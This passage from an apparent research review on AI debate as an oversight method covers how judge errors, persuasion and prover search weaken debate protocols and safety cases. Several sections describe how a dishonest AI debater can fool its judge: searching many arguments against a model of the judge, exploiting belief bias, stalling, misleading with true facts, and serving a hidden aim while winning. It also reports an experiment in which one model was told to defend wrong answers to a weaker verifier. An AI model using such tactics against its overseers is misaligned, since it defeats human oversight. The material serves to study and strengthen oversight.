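Alice's counts for all the other halves are true, so Bob can't win by challenging any of them. The game ends when the judge wrongly decides that 91 is prime, and Alice wins. If she had claimed the true count of 25, Bob could have challenged the same ranges until she had to say that 91 isn't prime, and she would have lost. Alice can therefore win every time with the false count, even though the judge is wrong about only one number in 100.

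The theorem still holds, since a judge who checked all hundred numbers alone would also count 26 primes. How much harm the mistake does depends on the claim. Suppose Alice says that there are at least 30 primes up to 100. The judge would count only 26, so however Alice splits the range, she has to claim more primes in at least one of the halves than the judge would find there. Bob keeps choosing a half where her claim is too high until they reach a single number that the judge knows isn't prime. The judge's belief that 91 is prime gives Alice one of the five extra primes she needs, but she can't get the other four.

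### How few judgements a verdict rests on

In their work on efficient debates, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a verifier must read, from the input and the transcript together, to decide a debate correctly. Their main theorem is that $O(\log n)$ bits are enough for every problem that debates can efficiently settle, where $n$ is the input length. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the verifier must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits, and letting it toss coins saves at most about three bits.

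For a problem that depends on every bit of a million-bit input, they estimate that the verifier needs at least around 20 queries. The general upper bound is $\log_2 s + 3$ queries for a circuit with $s$ gates. It comes from the game where Bob points to one wrong step. For a trillion gates, the verifier reads at most 43 bits. About 40 of them identify the step Bob points to, which is the only step the verifier judges.

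The result is encouraging if human time is the scarce resource, but the model assumes that the verifier reads every bit correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the use of human judgement as an open problem. The verifier makes so few queries that it has no other evidence to outweigh a wrong answer at the step Bob points to. Reading more wouldn't always help, because when the question is whether a count is even or odd, one misread bit still flips the result.

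### Letting Bob overrule the judge

In May 2025, Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI proposed a way to make debaters argue with a margin for human error. He starts from a plan that would be safe if people made no mistakes, or perhaps only random ones, but is unsafe with the answers they actually give. He then assumes that the human $H$ is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions and that nobody knows which ones:

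$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[H(x)\text{ is wrong}] \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution over questions that sets each question's weight. Irving hopes other methods can handle mistakes whose location is known.

Before the debate, Bob marks a set of questions whose total weight under $\mu$ is at most $\varepsilon$. If the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human's answer with any answer. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still works if the human is wrong on any $\varepsilon$-fraction of questions.

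In the prime game, if $\varepsilon$ is 1% and all hundred numbers have equal weight, Bob can overrule one answer. Alice can then no longer win with "at least 26 primes", because Bob overrules the judge on 91. More generally, if the judge makes at most one mistake, Bob can correct it, so no false claim wins against a competent Bob.

Bob can also abuse the rule by denying that 2 is prime. Against a judge who makes no mistakes, this leaves 24 primes and defeats the true claim that there are at least 25. The highest claim that is sure to win with any judge who makes at most one mistake is "at least 23", since the judge may have missed one prime and Bob can strike out another. True claims therefore need a margin of $2\varepsilon$, half for the judge's mistakes and half for Bob's interference, and Alice can't establish an exact count.

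Bob has to fix the marked set in advance. Otherwise he could wait and overrule whichever question came up. But the set has to cover everything anyone might ask a human, and a list of that size is impossible to write down. Irving's solution adapts cross-examination:

1. The debaters receive the question under debate.
2. The protocol saves a snapshot of Bob, which Irving calls Cliff.
3. To find out whether a question is marked, the protocol asks Cliff. It then resets Cliff to the snapshot, so that no answer can depend on an earlier one.
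4. The verifier draws questions from $\mu$ and checks that Cliff doesn't mark too many of them.
5. Alice and Bob debate. Both start from Cliff's state, so they can predict what Cliff will mark.

The fourth step needs no human answers, because only Cliff has to respond. However, Cliff must have a sensible view of every possible question before the debate begins. Irving considers building Cliff up gradually during the debate but doesn't know how, since different branches of an argument can lead to the same human question. It is also unclear what happens when the debaters have limited computing power. Bob can then mark only sets that have an efficient description, and the set of questions the judge gets wrong may not have one.

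### Which questions count, and who can measure ε

The bound on human error has no definite meaning until someone chooses $\mu$, which could be the distribution of questions that people normally meet or the distribution that trained debaters end up putting to the judge. These two distributions can be very different. In the prime game, the judge is wrong on 1% of all numbers but on nearly all of the numbers where debates with a skilled liar end.

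If $\mu$ describes everyday questions, the assumption that people are mostly right is more plausible. But debates about advanced science might end almost entirely on strange questions that make up a tiny share of everyday ones. Bob could mark all of these, and Alice could then prove nothing that depends on them. If $\mu$ describes the debaters' own questions, developers can at least observe it by watching the trained systems, but they have less reason to expect people to be right about such questions, and the distribution may shift during training. Irving accepts that the bound remains an assumption in both cases.

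In the comments on the UK AISI post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked how anyone could verify $\varepsilon$ by experiment, since many important questions have no known correct answers to compare the human's with. Irving replied that spending more can sometimes produce better answers, for example by paying for larger teams with more expertise and time. If $\mu$ is known, comparing such a team's answers with the ordinary judge's gives some information about $\varepsilon$, though it can't reveal mistakes that both make.

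Irving's other suggestion is that developers raise $\varepsilon$ until the debates stop making progress on the task, then lower it slightly. He concedes that this isn't a great option. It finds the largest margin that still allows useful work, but human error may be larger than that.

Dai also offered an analogy that replaces the human with a halting oracle, an imaginary black box that always correctly reports whether a given computer program will eventually stop. The debate is about one program, $T$, and all programs carry equal weight. If Alice can't work out whether $T$ stops, she has to rely on the oracle. But only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant to $T$, so Bob can mark every one of them. Alice then loses even though her claim is true and the oracle never makes a mistake.

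Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob chooses his marks after seeing the question. In the version with Cliff, he does. Irving's reply addressed only how to set $\varepsilon$. The objection seems serious for the protocol's usefulness, though it doesn't affect its soundness. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand and $\mu$ covers everything people normally get asked, all the evidence about a particular contract or protein is likely to fall within the share that Bob may overrule. The protocol would need a separate $\mu$ for each narrow topic, with its own estimate of human error.

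Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single fraction is too simple to describe human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation tends to push the mistakes in a particular direction. A bound on a judge's errors that holds when the judge is rested may fail when a skilled arguer is pressuring them.

### What a safety case assumes about human input

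A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company, in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers would train the agent through debate and keep training it while it works. They would also have to show that the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, and that so few wrong answers can't cause a disaster in this setting.

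The sketch uses a hypothetical computation $M$ to connect debate with truth. $M$ expands every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge every branch, which would take far too much compute to run. The debate is supposed to give the same answers as a slightly perturbed version of $M$, and the safety case assumes that these answers are mostly true.

UK AISI expects random errors in human input to average out during training and concentrates on systematic ones. The case needs one bound on how far human judgement departs from reality and another on how far the simulated judge departs from the humans it imitates. Developers could test human judges in areas with known answers, such as mathematics, but good performance there may not carry over to other subjects. In those subjects, developers could look for known biases, but they would miss unknown ones. The sketch's unresolved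 questions also include how small the systematic error has to be.

UK AISI excludes questions that involve value judgements, partly because it expects less systematic bias in technical ones. It still thinks getting good human input will be among the hardest parts of the case. One hope is to let debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong, as Bob does with Cliff.

In the prime game, a judge with a 1% error rate always gives the wrong verdict on the exact count, so a bound on the judge's mistakes isn't enough by itself. The safety case therefore also claims *stability*, which means that small changes in the probabilities fed into $M$ don't change its result. UK AISI left the space for evidence on that claim blank. It notes that its preferred protocol gives no answer to an unstable question, so a lack of stability may make the system less useful without making it unsafe.

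### Computations that survive wrong answers

A computation is *$\varepsilon$-robust* if its output stays the same when at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human answers it uses change. Chen and colleagues argue that this is a natural requirement for anything built on human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn doesn't mean much. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

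When judges share a false belief, only asking them a different question can help. For example, a judge who thinks that 91 is prime can still find with a short calculation that 7 divides it.

Suppose a company approves a contract if readers find at least 900 of its 1,000 passages acceptable. In a bad contract, 830 passages are acceptable, so 70 answers would have to change before the company approved it. If a reader consistently overlooks 20 of the 170 defects, the count rises only to 850 and the company still rejects the contract. But if the company required every passage to be acceptable, the same reader would lead it to approve a contract whose only defects were among those 20.

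The formal definition is stricter than the example suggests, because the output has to be stable on every input. A rule with a threshold of 900 meets the definition only if no contract has close to 900 acceptable passages, since one misjudged passage could change the output for such a contract. The fraction $\varepsilon$ also refers to the questions that come up in the computation. A reader who is right about 99% of ordinary clauses may do much worse on the clauses in this particular contract.

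### Why the algebraic proofs need more than a black box

A verifier can check a robust computation with a single prover and no opponent, even though Shamir's single-prover method fails when the computation includes calls to a human.

Shamir's method turns logical formulas into polynomials. It writes true as 1 and false as 0, and replaces "$x$ and $y$" with $xy$, "$x$ or $y$" with $1-(1-x)(1-y)$, and "not $x$" with $1-x$. The polynomials agree with the formulas on zeros and ones, but they also have values at other numbers. The prover makes claims about these polynomials, and the verifier tests those claims at random points in a large finite field, a number system with finitely many elements.

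Random testing works because two different polynomials rarely agree. If both are in one variable and have degree at most 100, they agree at no more than 100 points. In a field with about a million elements, a false polynomial therefore passes a random test with probability at most about 1 in 10,000. A lie about a single step of the computation makes the false polynomial differ from the true one at almost every point, so the verifier doesn't need to know where the lie is.

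The formula might include the question of whether a person would find a passage acceptable, with the passage encoded as a string of zeros and ones. To test the polynomial, the verifier would then need the person's answer when, say, the third digit is 48,213. No passage has that encoding, so there is nothing to show the person. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that these methods could be adapted to human judgement, since that would essentially require reading the code that implements that judgement.

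Some black boxes have the necessary structure. Chen and colleagues give a protocol for oracles that are polynomials of low degree, in which the verifier asks the oracle only one question. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions in the computation and another that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point and checks that the oracle's reply there matches the prover's. An ordinary database can be extended to a polynomial for this purpose. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Nobody has shown that human judgement has such a structure.

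Without some structure or robustness, a single prover can't save the verifier much work. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves this for a random oracle, a black box whose answers are random but stay fixed. For every time limit $t$, there are $t$-step computations that no such protocol can verify with a number of oracle queries that grows more slowly than $t$. Extra rounds of interaction don't help, and neither does limiting the number of oracle queries the prover can make.

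For example, if the question is whether the number of acceptable passages is even, a single lie changes the result, and a verifier who checks 100 of 1,000 answers at random has a 90% chance of missing it. Human answers are not random, so the theorem doesn't rule out a protocol that exploits some regularity in them.

### Spot-checking a robust computation

Chen and colleagues' main results use robustness to reduce the verifier's work. In the simplest version, the prover carries out the computation and commits to the complete list of questions and human answers with a short digital fingerprint, which lets the prover reveal single entries later but not alter them. The prover then gives a cryptographic proof that the computation, run on the answers in the list, accepts the claim. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random, asks the human those questions, and rejects if any answer differs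 from the list.

For $\varepsilon = 5\%$, this takes 40 human answers, whether the list has a thousand entries or a billion. If more than 5% of the entries are false, the chance that all 40 picks miss them is below $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%. If 5% or fewer are false, the computation would have given the same result with the real answers, because it is robust. Repeating the procedure reduces the chance of error further.

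This version is secure only against provers that can't break the cryptography. Another version is secure against provers with unlimited computing power and needs $O(\sigma/\varepsilon)$ human answers for a soundness error of $2^{-\sigma}$, provided that no question depends on earlier answers. If the questions come in $d$ successive layers that depend on earlier answers, it needs about $d$ times as many human answers, and the prover must also commit to a checksum of each layer at the start. Without the checksums, a dishonest prover could adjust the earlier layers to fit what the verifier had asked about the later ones.

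The theorems treat the human's answers as correct, so they don't directly cover a mistaken judge. But consistent mistakes reduce the margin. In the bad contract, a prover has to get 70 defective passages counted as acceptable, and each defect that the reader consistently overlooks is one fewer that the prover has to lie about.

| Defects the reader overlooks | False entries the prover needs | Chance that 40 random checks catch one |
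|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 95% |
| 20 | 50 | 87% |
| 60 | 10 | 33% |
| 70 | 0 | 0% |

If the judge is wrong on a fraction $\beta$ of the questions asked, the spot checks work as intended only if the computation can tolerate a fraction $\beta + \varepsilon$ of wrong answers. As long as $\beta$ is well below the total tolerance, the protection weakens gradually as $\beta$ grows. Once the judge's own mistakes are enough to change the result, the prover can answer every spot check as the judge would and still get a false claim accepted.

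### Sampling the sub-claims that matter

Li and colleagues bring robustness into debates where Alice breaks a claim down as she goes along. Suppose Alice says that a modelling assumption is justified because most published papers support it, and puts the share at two thirds. If the assumption is unjustified, at most half of the papers support it, so she is lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one of the papers she listed as supporting at random. The probability that she lied about it is at least $\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$.

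If Alice instead claims that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, a single lie is enough to create a false majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to find it. Under the protocol he doesn't need to, because he wins by pointing out that her argument is too sensitive.

The measure of sensitivity is *fractional block sensitivity*, $\rho$. Bob gives each sub-claim a non-negative weight so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight over all the sub-claims is $\rho$. Bob uses weights that achieve this minimum and picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her lies form a set whose reversal changes the conclusion, so he picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$.

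| Rule for the conclusion | What Alice claims | Lies needed | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99 papers | 66 support it | 17 | 3.9 |
| Majority of 99 papers | 50 support it | 1 | 50 |
| All of 1,000 passages acceptable | All are | 1 | 1,000 |

Bob doesn't have to know which sub-claims are false, so the protocol also avoids the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which the debaters themselves can't find the flaw in an argument.

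In the full protocol, Alice must break down whichever sub-claim Bob picks, and this continues for $d$ levels until the judge decides a single final question. At each level, Alice loses immediately if the sensitivity of her breakdown is above an agreed limit $\rho$. If her original claim is false, she loses with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, so repeating the protocol on the order of $\rho^d \log n$ times will almost certainly catch her. With 99 sub-claims per level, $\rho = 4$ and five levels, $\rho^d$ is 1,024, whereas the complete tree has about 9.5 billion final questions.

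This doesn't help with the exact count of primes. Each of Alice's split counts is right only if both halves are right, so $\rho = 2$ at every level. After seven levels, $\rho^d$ is 128, more than the hundred numbers in the range. The halving game needs only one question because Bob knows where the lie is.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats the human as a black box can do much better. If every breakdown in the tree has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least $0.9\rho^d$ human answers, even with help from an honest Bob. The theorem assumes that the final questions are all different. Its proof shows that, however the checker chooses its questions, another set of human answers would reverse the conclusion while differing only on questions the checker is unlikely to ask.

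The same argument applies to testing the judge. Suppose an auditor knows the correct answers and compares them with the judge's on a sample of the final questions. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, the judge could have a set of fixed mistakes that reverses the conclusion, yet a sample of 100 questions would have less than a 10% chance of including any of them.

The mistakes can also be rare. To overturn a claim that 66 of 99 papers support, the judge's errors have to change 17 of the 99 answers. If the same holds at every level, errors on $(17/99)^5$ of the final questions, or about one in 6,700, are enough if they fall in the worst places. Many more errors would be harmless if they were spread evenly, because no majority would change. But Alice chooses the breakdown and can look for one in which the judge's mistakes help her.

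### False alarms in repeated runs

Repeating the protocol raises the chance of catching a liar, but it also gives the judge more chances to reject an honest Alice. Li and colleagues don't state a rule for combining the runs, but their calculation counts Alice as caught if she loses at least one run. This is safe in their model because an honest Alice never loses.

Suppose instead that the judge wrongly rules against an honest Alice in a small fraction of runs. The table uses $\rho = 4$ and enough runs to catch a liar with 95% probability, assuming the judge never overlooks a lie.

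| Levels | Runs | Honest Alice wins every run, 0.1% false alarms | Honest Alice wins every run, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 99% | 90% |
| 3 | 191 | 83% | 15% |
| 5 | 3,067 | 5% | practically 0% |

With five levels, an honest Alice has a 90% chance of winning every run only if the judge gives a false alarm in at most about one run in 29,000.

A more lenient rule would allow Alice to lose a few runs. This can work with three levels, where a liar loses at least 1.6% of runs if the judge overlooks nothing. If the judge gives false alarms at most 1% of the time and overlooks at most 1% of lies, about 4,500 runs are enough to tell a liar from an honest Alice with 95% reliability. With five levels, a liar may lose as few as 0.1% of runs, while an honest Alice may lose 1%. In that case, no number of runs guarantees a correct verdict unless we know more about when the false alarms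 occur.

If the false alarms are random, a less demanding remedy is for the judge to answer each final question five times and go with the majority. A 1% error rate then falls to about 1 in 100,000, and an honest Alice has a 97% chance of getting through all 3,067 runs. This requires about 15,000 human answers.

This method doesn't correct consistent mistakes. Suppose the judge's false beliefs affect one final question in a thousand, weighted by how often Bob picks each question. Over 3,067 runs, Alice has a 95% chance of losing at least once because of these beliefs, even if she always states the truth.

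Alice can avoid this by predicting the judge's mistakes. She gives the judge's answer on the questions the judge gets wrong, and if her argument has enough margin for these errors, its conclusion still holds. In Li and colleagues' oracle model, Alice counts as honest when she does this. The verdict on the original claim can still be correct, but training on such verdicts rewards a debater for agreeing with the judge's errors, such as the belief that 91 is prime.

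## Theory: judges whose mistakes the arguer can cause

Suppose a person checks completed Sudoku grids but forgets the nine boxes. This person almost never makes a mistake on randomly filled grids, because fewer than one in $10^{27}$ has nine valid rows. But a prover can pass off many unsolvable puzzles as solvable by sending grids with valid rows and columns but invalid boxes.

A judge who believes that 91 is prime gets that question wrong whatever anyone says. The Sudoku checker makes mistakes only on certain grids, so its error rate depends on how hard the prover looks for those grids.

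### One convincing message is enough

When a prover sends a single certificate, the soundness error for a false claim $q$ is

$$s(q)=\max_{m}\ \Pr[\text{the judge accepts } q \text{ after reading } m].$$

The judge's performance on every other message makes no difference to this number.

Take a judge who sees through 99.9% of bad arguments. Suppose that each bad argument has a probability $p = 0.1\%$ of being one that fools this judge, independently of the others, and that the prover can try out $N$ arguments on a copy of the judge before sending one. The prover finds an argument that works with probability

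$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

| Arguments tried | Chance of finding one that fools the judge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

The copy could be a model that predicts human ratings. Irving and colleagues propose training such models because people don't have time to judge every debate.

Testing the judge on a sample of bad arguments gives little protection. If the probability $p$ that the judge accepts a bad argument is 0.3%, the judge has a 5% chance of passing a test of 1,000 bad arguments without a mistake, so a perfect score doesn't rule out this value at the 95% confidence level. Yet a prover who searches through 1,000 new bad arguments would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that this judge accepts.

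The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. If they aren't, searching may help the prover less or more than calculated. The 0.1% could come from one false claim in a thousand for which the judge will accept any argument, while no argument works for the other 999. Searching then gains the prover nothing. But a prover who learns from near misses will need fewer attempts than one who tries arguments at random. The judge's average error rate is the same in all these cases.

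Zhang and colleagues ran a small test that shows how extra attempts can help a prover. They told one language model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, to defend wrong answers to 198 hard science questions, with the smaller Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18. Their significance test for the difference implies that Haiku accepted the wrong answer both times on only three questions. A prover who could try both approaches and keep whichever worked would therefore have succeeded on 27 questions, or 13.6%. Some of that increase may be luck, since a model can respond differently on a second run, but a prover who can try again benefits from that luck too.

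### Asking again, or asking someone else

Majority voting makes errors more likely when an argument fools the judge more than half the time. If a judge has a 90% chance of accepting a false claim on each independent reading of an argument, a majority vote over eleven readings will accept the claim with probability 99.97%.

A stricter rule can still work if honest arguments for true claims are more convincing than any argument for a false one. Suppose honest arguments for true claims succeed 99% of the time, and no argument for a false claim succeeds more than 90% of the time. With 61 independent readings, the overseers could accept a claim if at most two readings reject it. They would then accept a false claim less than 5% of the time and a true one about 98% of the time. But if some argument for a false claim is as convincing as an honest argument for a true one, no number of readings will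 distinguish them.

Using different judges is more promising, provided that different arguments fool them. If each bad argument has an independent 0.1% chance of fooling each of five judges, it has about a 1 in 100 million chance of fooling a majority. The prover would have to try about 100 million arguments for a 63% chance of success, compared with 1,000 for a single judge. But if a tenth of the arguments that fool a judge exploit a weakness that all five share, 10,000 attempts are enough for the same chance.

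Overseers can also pick one judge at random after the prover has fixed the argument. The soundness error is then at most the largest share of the pool that any one argument can fool, where a judge counts as fooled if there is any chance they accept a false claim. This restores some of the protection that coin tosses give a verifier in an interactive proof, but computing that share requires knowing how the judges react to every argument.

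### Debate solves the judge's version of the game

Irving and colleagues' theorem lets the designer choose a judge $H$ that suits the problem. If a person with judgement $H'$ takes its place, perfect debaters still play perfectly, and the result is the exact value of

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\ H'(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots).$$

In Go, for example, the player who moves second gets 6.5 extra points to make up for the disadvantage. If a judge forgets this bonus, two perfect players will correctly settle who wins Go without it, and that winner may be the player who should have lost.

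*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) suggests studying how far the scoring can depart from the ideal before the winner changes. With a single certificate, one wrong acceptance is enough to change the verdict on a false claim. In a debate, a liar's argument also has to survive the opponent's replies. Suppose Bob has five good rebuttals to each of Alice's bad arguments, and each rebuttal independently fails to convince the judge 20% of the time. Bob then has no convincing rebuttal to 0.032% of her arguments. If Alice can search through 1,000 arguments, she has a 27% chance of finding one that survives. With ten rebuttals per argument, her chance is about 0.01%.

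But Bob can also exploit the judge. If Alice is telling the truth and Bob has the last word, he can search for a misleading rebuttal. With 1,000 to try and a 0.1% chance that each one works, he overturns the correct verdict 63% of the time. Giving Alice another turn helps only if she can repair the damage, and it may also give her the last word when she is lying. An opponent therefore protects the judge only if Irving and colleagues are right in their central claim that the truth is easier to defend than a lie.

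Some failures of this kind are detectable. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion at different points in the debate, since a debate in which every new statement changes the judge's mind isn't working. Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the speaking order. In their model the true answer is a number between 0 and 1, and each debater tries to pull the judge's final estimate in one direction. If optimal play leads to an estimate of 0.2 with one order and 0.8 with the other, at least one of the estimates is off by 0.3 or more, half the gap. A small gap doesn't show that the answer is right, since the judge could be equally wrong both times.

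Human judges may also fail to apply the rules of debate. Short debates work only if a debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, and Irving and colleagues worry that people will find this unintuitive. If Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still side with Bob because of the powerful one.

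### When the judge already believes the lie

Irving and colleagues point out that belief bias directly challenges their claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. A debate follows only one line of argument, so Bob may run out of turns before he reaches something the judge will accept.

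Kovařík and Carey's model of independent evidence shows when a longer debate would help. The judge's belief can be written as odds, and each new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by some factor. Suppose the judge starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the lie. In each round, the liar presents evidence that doubles the odds and the honest debater presents evidence that divides them by three. The odds fall by a third per round, and after twelve rounds they favour the truth. If the judge loses patience after six rounds, the lie wins because the odds still favour it by nearly 9 to 1.

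This judge starts with a wrong belief but weighs the evidence correctly. A judge with belief bias also underrates evidence for conclusions that sound wrong. If the honest debater's evidence divides the odds of the lie by only 1.8 instead of 3, each round multiplies those odds by about 1.1 overall, and the judge grows more confident in the lie as the debate goes on.

Irving and colleagues list several remedies. Overseers could take a majority vote of randomly chosen judges, which helps if the judges start with different beliefs. They could also give more weight to people who judge better. Tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predict belief bias, but people who score high on ordinary arguments may not do as well on arguments that an AI system has optimised against them. Training and better instructions might also help. In one line of research, people did better on science tests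 when they were asked what they knew instead of what they believed. Studies of whether time pressure affects belief bias have had mixed results.

The remaining remedy is to find out which questions people can't judge and avoid relying on debates about them. This could work even if nobody can reduce the bias.

Irving and colleagues expect that strong debaters would try to influence the judge's belief bias. Whether that helps or hurts depends on whether the bias is easier to reduce or to amplify. The PSPACE theorem doesn't show which is true of people, since its judge has no biases to exploit.

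The theorem also doesn't locate the threshold of judge performance that Irving and colleagues infer from it. It shows that a good enough judge exists for each problem in PSPACE, but not how much worse a judge can be before debate stops working. An accuracy score can't mark the threshold either. The Sudoku checker who forgets the boxes is right about nearly all random grids but useless against a competent liar. A better measure is how often an honest debater beats the strongest available liar. Irving and colleagues point out that honesty is the best strategy if the honest side wins against every liar, but an experiment can only include the liars that the experimenters manage to produce.

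### Garbled messages and influenced judges

Complexity theorists have also studied provers whose messages an adversary can tamper with. *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990) gives a weak verifier a trustworthy helper with unlimited computing power. An equally powerful adversary can block or rewrite the messages between them, and the verifier knows only that some of the helper's messages get through unaltered. In a closely related version, the verifier has several advisers, at least one of whom is honest. The motivating example is a court in which two lawyers know every detail of a case and the judge has little time.

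Feige and his co-authors prove that the verifier can settle every problem in PSPACE in this way. When two separate advisers disagree, it makes them play out the dispute as a game, taking turns to move, and the loser is the one who lied. With more advisers, it repeatedly picks two who disagree and discards the loser. None of this requires coin tosses. If the verifier can't tell which adviser sent which message, and the liars see the honest message before choosing theirs, PSPACE is also the limit of what it can settle, even with coin tosses.

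For problems with certificates, the verifier can simply ask everyone for a certificate and accept the claim if at least one is valid. This is safe because the verifier never mistakes an invalid certificate for a valid one. With a persuadable judge, the same rule would give every liar a separate chance to send something convincing.

Bishop and Dodis show in *Interactive Coding for Interactive Proofs* that interactive proofs for PSPACE can also withstand an adversary who corrupts a constant fraction of the communication. The adversary may know the full state of the prover and the verifier, except for the verifier's future coin tosses. One difficulty is that the two sides have to repeat part of the exchange when a message arrives garbled, and a dishonest prover could use this as an excuse to change an answer after seeing the next question.

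To fix this, the verifier draws a new random question whenever the exchange goes back a step. The two sides also compare short digital fingerprints of the conversation to detect when their records differ. If the original proof has $r$ rounds and each side may go back up to $U$ times, the soundness error grows by a factor of at most $2^{r+4U}$. For ten rounds and five steps back, that is $2^{30}$, or about a billion. Running 31 copies in parallel, each with a soundness error of 1/2 before this increase, keeps the total error to at most 1/2, and more copies reduce it further.

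The soundness proof does not need to treat corruption separately. A dishonest prover and an adversary on the channel can be treated as a single dishonest prover, because the verifier still receives some sequence of messages, and soundness already covers every such sequence. The limit on corruption matters only for completeness, since an adversary who could change everything would prevent an honest prover from convincing the verifier.

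This argument treats the verifier as a fixed procedure that takes messages as input. Suppose the prover sends the Sudoku verifier a note saying that the boxes don't need checking in this kind of puzzle. An algorithm would reject the note because it isn't a valid grid, but a person might believe it and skip the boxes. The message would then have changed the procedure, and the soundness theorem covers only the original procedure.

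If we count the person's reaction to such notes as part of a larger fixed procedure, $H'$, the liar and the adversary on the line again amount to a single dishonest prover. But the original theorem doesn't bound the soundness error of $H'$, which might be 100%. Encoding messages so that they arrive intact doesn't help either, because the persuasive message is the one the prover meant to send.

### Steering a judge who makes no mistakes

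A perfectly rational judge can still be influenced. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result honestly. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it.

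Without any investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A thorough one would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does best with a test that is positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Positive test, convicted | Negative test, acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

After a positive result, guilt and innocence are equally likely, so the judge convicts. The conviction rate is 60%, and 43% of innocent defendants go to prison. The judge has made no error of reasoning, because the judge's belief in the defendant's guilt still averages 30% over both results, as rational updating requires. But 60% of the time that belief is just high enough for a conviction, and the rest of the time it is zero.

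The verdicts that follow the test are right in 70 cases out of 100, which is no more accurate than acquitting everyone. If we treat "the defendant is guilty" as the prover's claim, the procedure has perfect completeness and a soundness error of 43%.

Kamenica and Gentzkow give a general condition for when such a sender benefits. Let $\hat v(\mu)$ be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver's belief is $\mu$, and let $V$ be the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $\hat v$. The sender benefits exactly when $V(\mu_0) > \hat v(\mu_0)$, where $\mu_0$ is the initial belief. For the prosecutor, $\hat v$ is 0 when the belief is below one half and 1 otherwise, so $V(\mu) = 2\mu$ up to one half, and $V(0.3) = 0.6$.

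A stricter standard of proof reduces the harm. If the judge convicts only when guilt is at least 95% likely, the prosecutor can get at most 2.3% of innocent defendants convicted. This calculation assumes the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and how common guilt is, while soundness in a proof system requires no such knowledge.

A second sender with opposite interests doesn't always help the receiver. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies senders who hold evidence that a receiver can verify. If presenting the evidence is costly, each sender reveals less when the other reveals more, and the receiver can end up worse off with two senders than with one. If hiding or falsifying information is costly instead, each sender reveals more when the other does, and adding a second sender doesn't leave the receiver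 worse off.

### Lying with true statements

Kovařík and Carey show that debaters can mislead even when every statement is true. In their *feature debates*, the world consists of many separate facts, and a debater can only reveal the true value of one fact at a time. The judge starts with accurate expectations about the world and updates them correctly on the revealed facts, except for ignoring that the debaters chose those facts to persuade.

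If each debater can reveal ten facts and the answer depends on at most ten, the honest debater can reveal them all and the judge gets the right answer. With eleven relevant facts, the judge's error can be as large as possible. Suppose the claim is that a reactor meets all eleven of its safety requirements, and the judge thinks each one is almost certainly unmet until somebody proves otherwise. The honest debater can prove only ten, so the opponent can get the claim rejected by spending its turns on irrelevant facts.

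A debater can also stall. When Alice raises the passport problem against Bali, Bob has to use a turn to explain that an expedited service solves it. If Alice can raise each such problem in one turn but Bob needs three turns to answer it, she can keep him from ever making his own case. Kovařík and Carey construct questions on which the liar can stall this way for as many rounds as needed.

More time would solve both of these problems. Holland and colleagues study a different one, in which the verdict is right but the debater chooses what else the judge learns. Their debater has two objectives, winning the debate ($\Phi$) and some hidden aim ($\Psi$), and maximises $\Phi + \lambda\Psi$ while keeping its expected performance on $\Phi$ above a required level. Since there are usually many ways to win, the debater can pick the one that best serves the hidden aim.

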